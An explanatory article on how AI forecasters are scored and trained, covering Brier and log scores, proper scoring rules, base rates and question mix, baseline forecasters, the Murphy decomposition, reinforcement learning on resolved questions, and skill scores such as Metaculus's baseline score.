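# Base rates, question mix and baseline forecasters in scoring and training AI forecasters

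## How are AI forecasters scored and trained?

An AI forecaster is a system, nearly always built around a large language model, that estimates how likely a future event is. A user might ask it whether a bill will pass before a certain date. It answers with a probability, which anyone can score against the outcome after that date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating the probability of a Yes from information available strictly before the forecast.

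The best of these systems have improved quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several of them were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The comparison is limited because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from there. In November 2026, Alexander made a stronger claim in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Such claims rest on average scores over many questions, and developers use much the same scores to train their models.

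### One question from start to finish

"Will Donald Trump have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30?" was a question on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. The question is binary, which means its answer is either Yes or No, and criteria written in advance define what counts as a Yes. Settling the question is called resolution.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, gave this question to a language model they trained to forecast, with a forecast date of 11 June 2026, nineteen days before the deadline. The outcome was already public when they ran the test, so they filtered the model's web searches to exclude anything published after the forecast date. The model started at a probability of 0.15, drifted down to 0.10 as it read about the hostility between the two governments, and finally submitted 0.20, and the question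 resolved No.

The usual grade for such a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. This forecast scored (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04, which is very good, even though the research behind it was poor. The filter had rejected two of the pages the model tried to open, and one of the few articles it found dated from August 2024. A single score is weak evidence of forecasting skill, so evaluators average over hundreds of questions.

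The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for everything else, so higher is better. A forecast of 0.8 fares like this under the two rules:

| Outcome | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
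| No | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |

The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 0.99 and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, and saying 0.999 would be barely worse. The log score for the same two mistakes falls from −4.6 to −6.9, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets minus infinity.

When a question has more than two possible outcomes, such as which of five candidates will win, the Brier score sums the squared gaps over all the outcomes and can be as high as 2. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.626 for its best model on a set that includes many such questions, where spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771. Anyone who read 0.626 as a binary score would wrongly think this useful forecaster was terrible.

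### Why the honest forecast scores best

Suppose the event has a true probability q and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the outcome is Yes and the Brier score is (1 − p)²; otherwise it is p². On average, then:

E[(p − y)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) give the same proof for their own benchmark in *Foresight Arena*. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. If the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, a report of 0.8 gets 0.22, and a report of 1.0 gets 0.30. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse, as is the case here. The log score is also strictly proper.

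Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. One such rule penalizes the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference. If an event's true probability is 0.7, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while one who rounds up to 1.0 has an expected penalty of only 0.30. A model trained on this rule would learn to exaggerate.

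The second term, q(1 − q), is out of the forecaster's hands. It is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and just under 0.05 for one with a 95% chance. A forecaster who knew every true probability exactly would still get these scores on average. (A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 does similar bookkeeping for whole sets of questions, where nobody knows the true probabilities.)

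"True probability" depends on what the forecaster could have known. For a die roll, there is nothing more to find out and q is 1/6. For an election, q is different for a forecaster who has read the polls and one who has not. Ye and colleagues use this to split a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, the loss from not finding evidence that was available on the forecast date, and a reporting gap, the loss from stating a probability that does not match the evidence found. Properness addresses only the reporting gap, because it makes the honest report optimal given what the forecaster has read, however little that was.

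### Four forecasters to compare with

An average Brier score of 0.21 is hard to interpret alone, so evaluators compare it with a baseline forecaster's score on the same questions. Four kinds of baseline are common.

The uniform forecaster gives every outcome the same probability, so on binary questions it always forecasts 0.5 and scores 0.25. The base-rate forecaster gives every question the same probability, which is the share of questions that resolve Yes, either in the set itself or in an earlier one. The crowd baseline pools the probabilities of many human forecasters, often by taking their median. The market baseline is the price on a prediction market, where a contract that pays a dollar on Yes and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%.

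The market price works as a forecast because traders have money at stake. Levy (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* that anyone who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up.

These comparisons make a score easier to interpret. In an example from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, an agent gives an event a probability of 0.80, the market gives it 0.60, and the event happens. The agent scores 0.04 and the market 0.16. The difference of 0.12 is the agent's edge on that question. A skill score expresses the same kind of comparison as a ratio.

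### Training on resolved questions

Developers train forecasters by reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts at a task, a program grades each attempt with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. A forecast can't be graded against the outcome until the outcome is known, so training would be very slow if every question were about next year. Developers therefore use questions that have already resolved, but whose outcomes came after the end of the model's training data. The forecasting startup Mantic used about 10,000 such questions, dated from August 2024 to December 2025, for the work described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

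A rollout is one attempt at one question. It may include web searches and pages of reasoning, and it ends in a stated probability. Higher rewards are better but lower Brier scores are better, so developers flip the sign of the Brier score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses minus the Brier score as the reward, and Afifi and colleagues use one minus the Brier score. These rewards differ only by a constant, so they rank forecasts identically. When the model never submits an answer, Afifi and colleagues give it a reward of 0.55. It would get 0.75 for a forecast of 0.5, so it can always do better by answering.

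Mantic tried both scoring rules and found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, probably because the Brier score is bounded, so one very bad forecast cannot dominate a batch.

Whether the algorithm should encourage a rollout with a reward of 0.84 depends on what else the model might have done with the same question. The algorithm therefore uses each rollout's advantage, which determines how strongly to reinforce or discourage it. An older approach trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each rollout's reward with the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't need the second network, so it uses about 40% less memory, according to Levy. Instead, the model attempts the same question several times, and GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average. Training then makes rollouts above the average more likely and those below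 it less likely. Afifi and colleagues and Mantic both used eight attempts per question.

Suppose a model makes four rollouts on a question whose true probability is 0.2, with one minus the Brier score as the reward:

| Forecast | Reward if No | Advantage if No | Reward if Yes | Advantage if Yes | Advantage on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.99 | +0.105 | 0.19 | −0.295 | +0.025 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | +0.075 | 0.36 | −0.125 | +0.035 |
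| 0.40 | 0.84 | −0.045 | 0.64 | +0.155 | −0.005 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.135 | 0.75 | +0.265 | −0.055 |

If the question resolves No, the strongest push goes to 0.10, which is too low. If it resolves Yes, the algorithm discourages the correct answer and rewards 0.50 most. Only in the last column, which weights the two outcomes by their true chances, does 0.20 come out ahead. The model never sees that column. It sees one outcome per question and has to get the average by practising on a great many of them. (GRPO as first published also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, a step that Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues drop because it can distort the probabilities a model learns to report.)

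Levy tested how much this noise hurts training, using school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one copy of a small model for right answers. For a second copy, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a random Yes or No from it, and rewarded the model according to the draw. A third copy was rewarded only for correct formatting. Levy ran the noisy version twice with different random draws. One run ended up closer to the model trained on right answers, and the other closer to the model trained only on formatting. Levy concluded that training on market prices was better than training on outcomes.

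Two runs of a small model are weak evidence, and larger projects have since succeeded with outcome training. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe, trains a model on 1,024 market questions with 32 forecasts for each. The model's average Brier score on later questions it had not seen fell from 0.200 to 0.171. Always forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.250 on those later questions, and always forecasting the base rate of the training questions would have scored 0.229.

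### The puzzle of 0.10 and 0.25

Published Brier scores for strong AI forecasters vary widely. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports a score of 0.102 on ForecastBench for a preview version of xAI's Grok 4.20. Afifi and colleagues report 0.254 for their trained model and 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Taken at face value, the last two scores are poor, because a forecaster who answered 0.5 to every question would have scored slightly better, at 0.250.

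But the questions were very different. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions whose market price on the forecast date was between 0.10 and 0.90, which removed the near-certainties that everyone scores well on, and they hid the price from the models. On the 104 questions priced between 0.30 and 0.70, even the market scored no better than 0.232. ForecastBench's description includes no such filter. It mixes questions from prediction platforms with others that a program generates from economic, financial and similar data. Its published scores are adjusted for difficulty, but the adjustment puts forecasters on ForecastBench's own scale and doesn't make their scores comparable with those on a separate set of Polymarket questions.

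The choice of questions alone can more than double a forecaster's average Brier score. A forecaster who knows every true probability exactly will average about 0.10 on events that each have an 11% chance of happening, and 0.25 on coin flips. Two forecasters with these scores may therefore be equally skilled, and we can't tell without knowing how much of each score came from the questions.

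## How much of a raw score comes from the questions?

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) ran 12 configurations of AI forecasting agents five times each on the same 400 ForecastBench questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62.2% of the variance in the scores of single attempts, and differences between configurations accounted for 2.7%. The remaining 35.1% came from differences between repeated attempts and from some configurations doing better on particular questions.

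The 2.7% would probably be larger in a more varied pool, since all 12 configurations came from one research project. The 62.2% also includes luck that every forecaster shares. When an event with a one-in-ten chance happens, everyone who forecast it sensibly gets a bad score. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of this luck, but not the effect of choosing easy or hard questions.

### Three parts of a Brier score

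The standard tool for taking an average score apart is the decomposition that Allan Murphy (a different Murphy) published in 1973. It begins by grouping the questions by the probability the forecaster stated. Suppose n_k questions received the forecast f_k, and a fraction o_k of them resolved Yes. The algebra is the same as for a single event with true probability q, with o_k in place of q, so the average Brier score within the group is:

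(f_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k)

The first term is the group's calibration error. The second is zero if every question in the group resolved the same way and largest if they split evenly. To average the second term over all groups, weight each group by its share of the questions, w_k = n_k / N, and write ō for the base rate of the whole set:

Σ w_k o_k(1 − o_k) = ō − Σ w_k o_k² = ō(1 − ō) − Σ w_k (o_k − ō)²

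The last step works because the average of some squares equals the square of their average plus their variance. Putting the pieces together:

Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + Σ w_k (f_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k (o_k − ō)²

= uncertainty term + calibration error − discrimination

Here is a forecaster who answered 20 questions, six of which resolved Yes, so the base rate is 0.3:

| Forecast | Questions | Resolved Yes | Share Yes | Squared gap from forecast | Squared gap from base rate |
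|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The uncertainty term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Averaging the last two columns, weighted by the number of questions, gives a calibration error of 0.0125 and a discrimination of 0.085. The Brier score is therefore 0.21 + 0.0125 − 0.085 = 0.1375, and averaging the 20 squared errors directly gives the same number.

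*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports these components for five models on questions that AI agents wrote. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. Other agents then rejected drafts that looked ambiguous, hard to resolve or poor tests of forecasting. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, nearly all about events between October and December 2025. In January 2026 another group of agents resolved 436 of them Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled five, so the base rate was 29.2% and the uncertainty term was 0.207.

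| Model | Uncertainty term | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.207 | 0.013 | 0.085 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | 0.207 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.207 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.207 | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.207 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.179 |

(Some rows are off by 0.001 because of rounding.) The models differ more in discrimination than in calibration error. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but scored worse because it was worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. The first three models used the same research, which GPT-5 gathered, so the gaps between them come from judgment, not searching.

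Mistakes in resolving questions also affect scores. An expert checked 100 of the agents' resolutions and found two with the wrong answer and two questions that the agents should have annulled. A wrong resolution changes a question's Brier score by at most 1, so two per hundred can shift an average by up to 0.02. That is more than the gap between the top two models, although the same mistakes affect all five models.

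The decomposition also has weaknesses, which Merkle and Hartman (2018) review in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. It needs several questions at each stated probability, so analysts round forecasts into bins (Bosse and colleagues used ten). The estimated components are also biased. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, for example, every group holds one question, whose observed frequency is 0 or 1. The whole Brier score then counts as calibration error, and discrimination comes out at its maximum possible value, even for someone guessing at random. The bias is milder but still present with a handful of questions per bin.

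### What a constant forecast scores

A forecaster who always states the base rate has no calibration error and no discrimination, so their Brier score equals the uncertainty term. Their log score is ō ln ō + (1 − ō) ln(1 − ō), in nats (natural-log units).

| Share of questions resolving Yes | Brier score of constant forecast | Log score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | −0.199 |
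| 10% | 0.09 | −0.325 |
| 30% | 0.21 | −0.611 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 |

The forecaster in the 10% row knows nothing about any individual question, yet its 0.09 looks better than the score of every model that Bosse and colleagues tested. On their set, the same strategy would have scored 0.207. (Skill scores, which come next, are an attempt to correct for this.)

### Equal shares of Yes, unequal difficulty

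Two question sets with the same base rate have the same uncertainty term even if one is much harder to forecast, so the term doesn't measure how hard the questions are.

Suppose every question in one set is a coin flip, with a true probability of 0.5, while in another set half the questions have a true probability of 0.05 and half have 0.95. About 50% of the questions in each set resolve Yes, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 on both. But a forecaster who knows every true probability has an expected score of 0.25 on the coin flips and 0.0475 on the other set. The uncertainty term in the decomposition is 0.25 for both sets, while the discrimination term is zero for the coin flips and 0.45² = 0.2025 for the other set.

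Low discrimination can mean that the forecaster is poor or that nobody could have known which questions were more likely to resolve yes. The decomposition uses only forecasts and outcomes, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

ForecastBench contains questions close to both extremes. Some ask whether a company's share price will be higher on a later date than on the forecast date. Share prices are close to a random walk, and Kevin Murphy's best system got a Brier score of about 0.25 on these questions, no better than always answering 0.5. On 40 questions about facts in Wikipedia articles, it scored about 0.03. Half of these asked whether a vaccine for some disease would exist within one to three months, and all of them resolved No. Another five asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record, and all resolved Yes.

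The base rate limits how hard a set of questions can be. The average of q(1 − q) over a set can never exceed ō(1 − ō), so a perfect forecaster can always expect a fairly low score on a lopsided set. If only 10% of questions are expected to resolve Yes, for example, the expected score is at most 0.09. With a 50% base rate, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, so a balanced set may be easy or hard.

### Do "No"-heavy sets flatter forecasters?

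People often complain that forecasters look better than they are when most questions resolve No. One way to test this is to reword the questions and see which forecasters are affected.

Take the set with 10% Yes and flip a coin for each question. On heads, reword the question to ask the opposite, so "Will the bill pass by June?" becomes "Will the bill fail to pass by June?" Nothing about the world has changed, but about half of the questions now resolve Yes. A forecaster who is informed and consistent, and who gave the original event a probability of p, now answers 1 − p to the reworded question. The outcome y has become 1 − y, and so the score is:

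((1 − p) − (1 − y))² = (p − y)²

This forecaster's score doesn't change. The constant forecaster's score rises from 0.09 to about 0.25 if it adjusts to the new base rate by forecasting 0.5, or to about 0.41 if it keeps forecasting 0.1.

Rewording the questions changes the components of the informed forecaster's score but not the total. Suppose the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.06. Before the rewording, that score is an uncertainty term of 0.09 minus a discrimination term of 0.03. Afterwards, it is 0.25 minus 0.19. The forecaster seems to have become about six times better at discriminating, although it has learned nothing new. Merkle and Hartman describe the same problem in geopolitical tournaments, where the organisers' choice of which candidate or outcome to list first is arbitrary. They suggest averaging the components over many possible labellings.

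Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the negation test in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, using PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old. They compared it with GleanGen, an internal prediction market where Google employees trade a virtual currency. On 78 events that were open on 1 August 2022, the model's Brier score was 0.1221, slightly better than the market's 0.1334. When the researchers reworded every event to its opposite and subtracted the model's answers from 1, its score worsened to 0.1814. On average, the probabilities it gave to an event and to its opposite added up to only about 0.86, so it was giving low probabilities whichever way the event was worded.

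This bias also distorted comparisons between prompts. Asking the model to explain itself before answering raised its probabilities, and so did some of the other strategies the researchers borrowed from good human forecasters. None of those strategies beat the simplest prompt. Pratt and colleagues think this was because most of the events didn't happen, so anything that raised the probabilities was likely to hurt the score.

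They also proposed a correction, the weighted Brier score, which averages the score on Yes questions and the score on No questions with equal weight. The market beats the model on this measure, 0.1746 to 0.1955. But the weighted score isn't proper. If a quarter of the questions resolve Yes, it counts each Yes question three times as heavily as each No question, so a forecaster who believes an event has a 25% chance would do best by reporting 50%. Rewording the questions is a better test because it doesn't change the score of an honest, consistent forecaster.

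The complaint holds for forecasters who lean towards No, and for comparisons of raw scores between a lopsided set and a balanced one. It doesn't hold in general, because some models lean towards Yes, and a set where most questions resolve No penalizes them. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), 12 language models gave an average forecast of about 57% on 31 questions, of which 14 (45%) resolved Yes. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested averaged between 37% and 42% on a set where 29% resolved Yes.

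### How often questions resolve Yes

Published question sets vary a lot in their share of Yes:

| Question set | Date | Resolved Yes | Uncertainty term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GleanGen, validation set | Published 2024 | 140 of 351 (40%) | 0.240 | Pratt and colleagues |
| GleanGen, test set | Published 2024 | 118 of 341 (35%) | 0.226 | Pratt and colleagues |
| Human tournament questions given to 12 models | Published 2024 | 14 of 31 (45%) | 0.248 | *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* |
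| Metaculus AI tournament | April–June 2025 | 25 of 113 (22%) | 0.172 | Kevin Murphy |
| ForecastBench, market questions | 26 October 2025 | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.120 | Kevin Murphy |
| ForecastBench, market questions | 9 November 2025 | 11 of 100 (11%) | 0.098 | Kevin Murphy |
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | 26 October 2025 | 44% of 100 | 0.246 | Kevin Murphy |
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | 9 November 2025 | 41% of 100 | 0.242 | Kevin Murphy |
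| Questions written by AI agents | October–December 2025 | 436 of 1,494 (29%) | 0.207 | Bosse and colleagues |

ForecastBench takes its market questions from forecasting platforms and generates its dataset questions with a program. About 11% of the 126 Polymarket questions in the two samples resolved Yes, as did 18% of the 44 from Manifold, another prediction market. Of the 20 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, 15% resolved Yes, but 20 questions are too few to say much about the platform. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes over the long run.

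These differences matter for anyone reading an overall score. Kevin Murphy's best agent had a Brier score of about 0.026 on the market questions, where it could see the crowd's forecast, and 0.139 on the dataset questions. An overall score that weights the two halves equally, as ForecastBench's does, averages two very different numbers. (ForecastBench also adjusts its published scores for difficulty, by a method covered later.)

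The share of Yes outcomes depends on how researchers collect and count questions. ForecastBench asks each dataset question about several future dates. Across the 591 dates that had passed when Kevin Murphy analysed the samples, the share of Yes outcomes was 35%, lower than the figures in the table.

A subtler problem is that some questions can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at their deadline. Anyone who gathers resolved questions before all the deadlines have passed will therefore tend to collect too many that resolved Yes. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. On 17 April 2023, Metaculus asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May. It lifted off on 20 April, and the question resolved Yes at once. If it had stayed on the ground, the question would have remained open until the end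 of the month.

### Why "No" is the usual answer

Most forecasting questions ask whether something will change, and over a few weeks or months most things don't. Bosse and colleagues found that when a question asked whether a large institution's announced plan would happen within three months, the answer was nearly always "No". One such question asked whether Canada Post and a union would ratify their collective agreements by a certain date. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a shorter account of the same project, attributes this to the long timelines of governments and bodies like the EU.

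A question's wording determines whether the status quo counts as Yes or No. The swimming questions in ForecastBench asked whether a record would still stand, so the status quo was Yes. Question writers more often ask whether something new will happen, which makes the status quo No.

Deadlines and precise criteria also make questions more likely to resolve No. Pratt and colleagues point out that without a deadline, a question such as whether AI will reach human-level capabilities could never resolve No, because it might always happen later. Question writers also have to replace a vague event with a specific one, such as a certain score on a certain benchmark, and each added condition is another way for the answer to be No. Some ForecastBench questions asked whether conflict events or deaths in a country would exceed ten times their recent average. None of the 20 such questions in Kevin Murphy's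 samples resolved Yes.

Splitting one event into many yes-or-no questions makes most of them resolve No. If an event has k possible outcomes and a platform lists each as its own question, exactly one resolves Yes, so the share of Yes is 1/k. Polymarket did this with the 2024 US presidential election. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of the platform's records, follows the separate markets on Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden, Nikki Haley and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. One settled at Yes and four at No.

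The extra questions also lower the average Brier score. On 17 October 2024 the prices were about 0.62 for Trump, 0.38 for Harris and 0.001 for each of the others. As forecasts, the Trump and Harris prices each scored about 0.144. The other three scored almost zero, so the average over all five markets was 0.057. Adding three candidates with no real chance made the market look more than twice as accurate, although the Trump and Harris prices were the same.

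### Lead time and nearly settled questions

A question usually gets easier as its resolution approaches. Suppose an event has a 50% chance today, and tomorrow's news is equally likely to move that to 20% or 80%. A perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25 if it answers today and 0.16 if it answers tomorrow, even though the question, the eventual outcome and the base rate are the same.

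How much the score improves as an event approaches depends on how much news arrives. Jia and colleagues found that Polymarket's prices on NBA games in the 2026 season had an average Brier score of 0.2047 a day before the game and 0.1999 an hour before, which is hardly any improvement. The price a day ahead already reflected most of what anyone could know, and the remaining uncertainty would be resolved only during the game.

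Halawi and colleagues compared forecasts from up to five dates per question. The crowd's average Brier score was 0.149 over all five dates and 0.162 over the first three. The questions were scheduled to stay open for about 70 days on average, but many resolved early, and the average time to resolution was 42 days. The researchers chose forecast dates based on each question's scheduled closing date and dropped any that fell after the resolution. Spacing the dates evenly between opening and resolution would have bunched them near the start for questions that resolved early, giving a clue that the answer was Yes.

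Differences in lead time can be much larger than this. The dataset questions in *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, have resolution dates from seven days to ten years ahead. Kevin Murphy's samples could include only the forecasts for 7, 30 and 90 days, because the later dates had not arrived. A score from a recent question set therefore mostly measures short-range forecasting.

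Questions that are nearly settled when the forecaster sees them have a particularly strong effect on average scores. In the data from Halawi and colleagues, about half of the crowd's forecasts were probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and the crowd scored 0.240 on those. Its overall score was 0.149, so it must have scored roughly 0.05 on the rest.

One of their examples was whether Kevin McCarthy would resign from the US House of Representatives by 30 November 2023. On the last day, news articles reported that he had announced nothing, and the crowd's forecast was 1%. The researchers' system gave a probability of 20%. The question resolved No, so the system's Brier score was 0.04 and the crowd's was 0.0001. A score of 0.04 would be excellent as an average, but 20% was a bad forecast for this question.

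A developer can improve a forecaster's average score just by adding questions whose outcomes are nearly certain. Suppose a forecaster scores 0.20 on a set of open questions, and the developer adds an equal number of questions about events that each have a 2% chance. If the forecaster answers 0.02 to all of the new questions, its expected score on them is about 0.02, and its average falls to about 0.11. The price filter that Afifi and colleagues used has the opposite effect because it removes such questions.

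## What does a skill score against a uniform or base-rate forecast show?

A skill score compares a forecaster's average score with a baseline's average score on the same questions. With the Brier score, the formula is:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill, with no lower limit. The edge is the baseline's score minus the forecaster's, so skill is the edge divided by the baseline's score.

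Either measure can reverse a comparison of raw scores. Here the baseline always states the base rate:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions resolving Yes | 10% | 50% |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Baseline's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Edge | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Skill | −0.33 | +0.20 |

The score of 0.12 looks better than 0.20, but the forecaster on set A would have done better by answering 10% to every question.

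Within one set of questions, edge and skill both rank forecasters in the same order as their raw scores, because everyone has the same baseline. Edge is measured in Brier units, and the edge over 200 questions is the average of the 200 single-question edges. The gap between two forecasters' edges is also the same whichever baseline we choose. Skill has none of these properties, but it doesn't depend on the scale of the Brier score. For example, *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses a Brier score half as large as the summed version for a football match that can end in a win, draw or loss. Halving the score halves every edge but leaves every skill score unchanged.

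Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, report edges. They gave six models the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with no search results. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which gives edges of 0.024 to 0.033 and skills of about 0.11 to 0.15. By the dates in the paper, the training data of three of these models runs past 30 June 2025, so they may have read about some of the outcomes. (The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score anyway.)

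### The uniform baseline

The uniform forecast always scores 0.25 on binary questions. With K outcomes, it gives each a probability of 1/K. Under the summed Brier score, it misses by 1 − 1/K on the outcome that happens and by 1/K on each of the others:

(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)(1/K)² = 1 − 1/K

A uniform forecast has a summed Brier score of 0.67 for three outcomes and 0.80 for five. For two outcomes it is 0.50, twice the usual 0.25, because the summed score adds the equal squared errors on Yes and No.

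Papers often call this baseline a random guess, but the phrase is ambiguous. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives 0.25 as the Brier score of a random guess, compared with 0.18 to 0.22 for the models, while Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give about 1/3. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, whereas one who draws a probability uniformly at random between 0 and 1 scores 1/3 on average, since that is the mean of p² over that range. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 therefore has a skill score of 0.20 against the first baseline and 0.40 against the second.

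Evaluators also use uniform forecasts to replace missing or unusable answers. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this whenever a model fails to give a usable answer. The substitute assumes no knowledge of the question, so it penalizes failures more than a base-rate forecast would when one outcome is much more common. If 10% of binary questions resolve Yes, each failure gets a Brier score of 0.25, while filling in the base rate would score 0.09 on average.

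### Metaculus's baseline score

Metaculus compares its users with a uniform forecast through the log score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives this formula for binary questions, where P is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened:

baseline score = 100 × (ln P − ln 0.5) ÷ ln 2 = 100 × (1 + log₂ P)

On Metaculus's baseline score for yes/no questions, a forecast of 50% gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 100. The score is the skill formula applied to log scores and multiplied by 100. A forecaster who says 80% gets +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, that forecast averages +28. Exaggerating to 90% would lower the average to +21. Metaculus restricts forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897.

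For a question with N options, the uniform forecast gives each option a probability of 1/N, and the divisor is ln N. For questions about a quantity or a date, users give a probability density over a range, and the baseline is a flat density. Metaculus chose a divisor of 2 for these questions so that average scores would roughly match those on binary questions.

The published score also depends on timing. Metaculus averages it over the whole period the question was scheduled to be open, counting zero for the time before the user's first forecast and after any early resolution. The site's Baseline Accuracy ranking adds up each user's scores over many questions, so someone who forecasts on more questions can outrank someone with a better average.

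On a skewed set, nobody needs to know anything about individual questions to beat a uniform forecast. The table shows what a forecaster gets by always stating the correct base rate:

| Share of questions resolving Yes | Skill against uniform (Brier) | Metaculus baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | +71 |
| 10% | 0.64 | +53 |
| 30% | 0.16 | +12 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

As of November 2023, the average score on Metaculus's binary questions was +13. With the long-run Yes share of about 30% mentioned earlier, someone who answered 30% to everything would average about +12. The comparison is a little unfair to the users, because the zeros for late starts and early resolutions pull their scores towards 0. Still, a positive baseline score is weak evidence of knowing anything about particular questions. (Rewording half the questions to ask the opposite would take away the constant forecaster's whole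 advantage.)

The choice of baseline can change the sign of a skill score. The smallest model that Li and colleagues tested, a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, scored 0.234, which is a skill of +0.06 against the uniform forecast but −0.08 against the base rate.

### Hindsight and past base rates

The base rate in these examples comes from the test questions themselves, so nobody could have known it when making the forecasts. The alternative is to use the rate from earlier questions. If a share ō of the test questions resolve Yes, a constant forecast of c scores:

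ō(1 − ō) + (c − ō)²

The hindsight rate makes the second term zero, so no constant forecast can beat it. A past rate scores worse by the square of the change in the rate. Suppose 40% of past questions resolved Yes but only 10% of the test questions do. The past-rate baseline then scores 0.18, and the forecaster who scored 0.12 on set A has a skill of +0.33 against it, compared with −0.33 against the hindsight rate.

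The Thinking Machines training recipe from the opening section used a past rate as its baseline, which scored 0.229 on the test questions. Against that baseline, training raised the model's skill from 0.13 to 0.25. The trained model's skill would be 0.32 against a uniform forecast.

Past rates go out of date, which can make forecasts as well as baselines less accurate. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, found that American seasonal outlooks were too cool and too dry. He linked this to 1995–98 being warmer and wetter than 1961–90, the period used to calculate the normal values.

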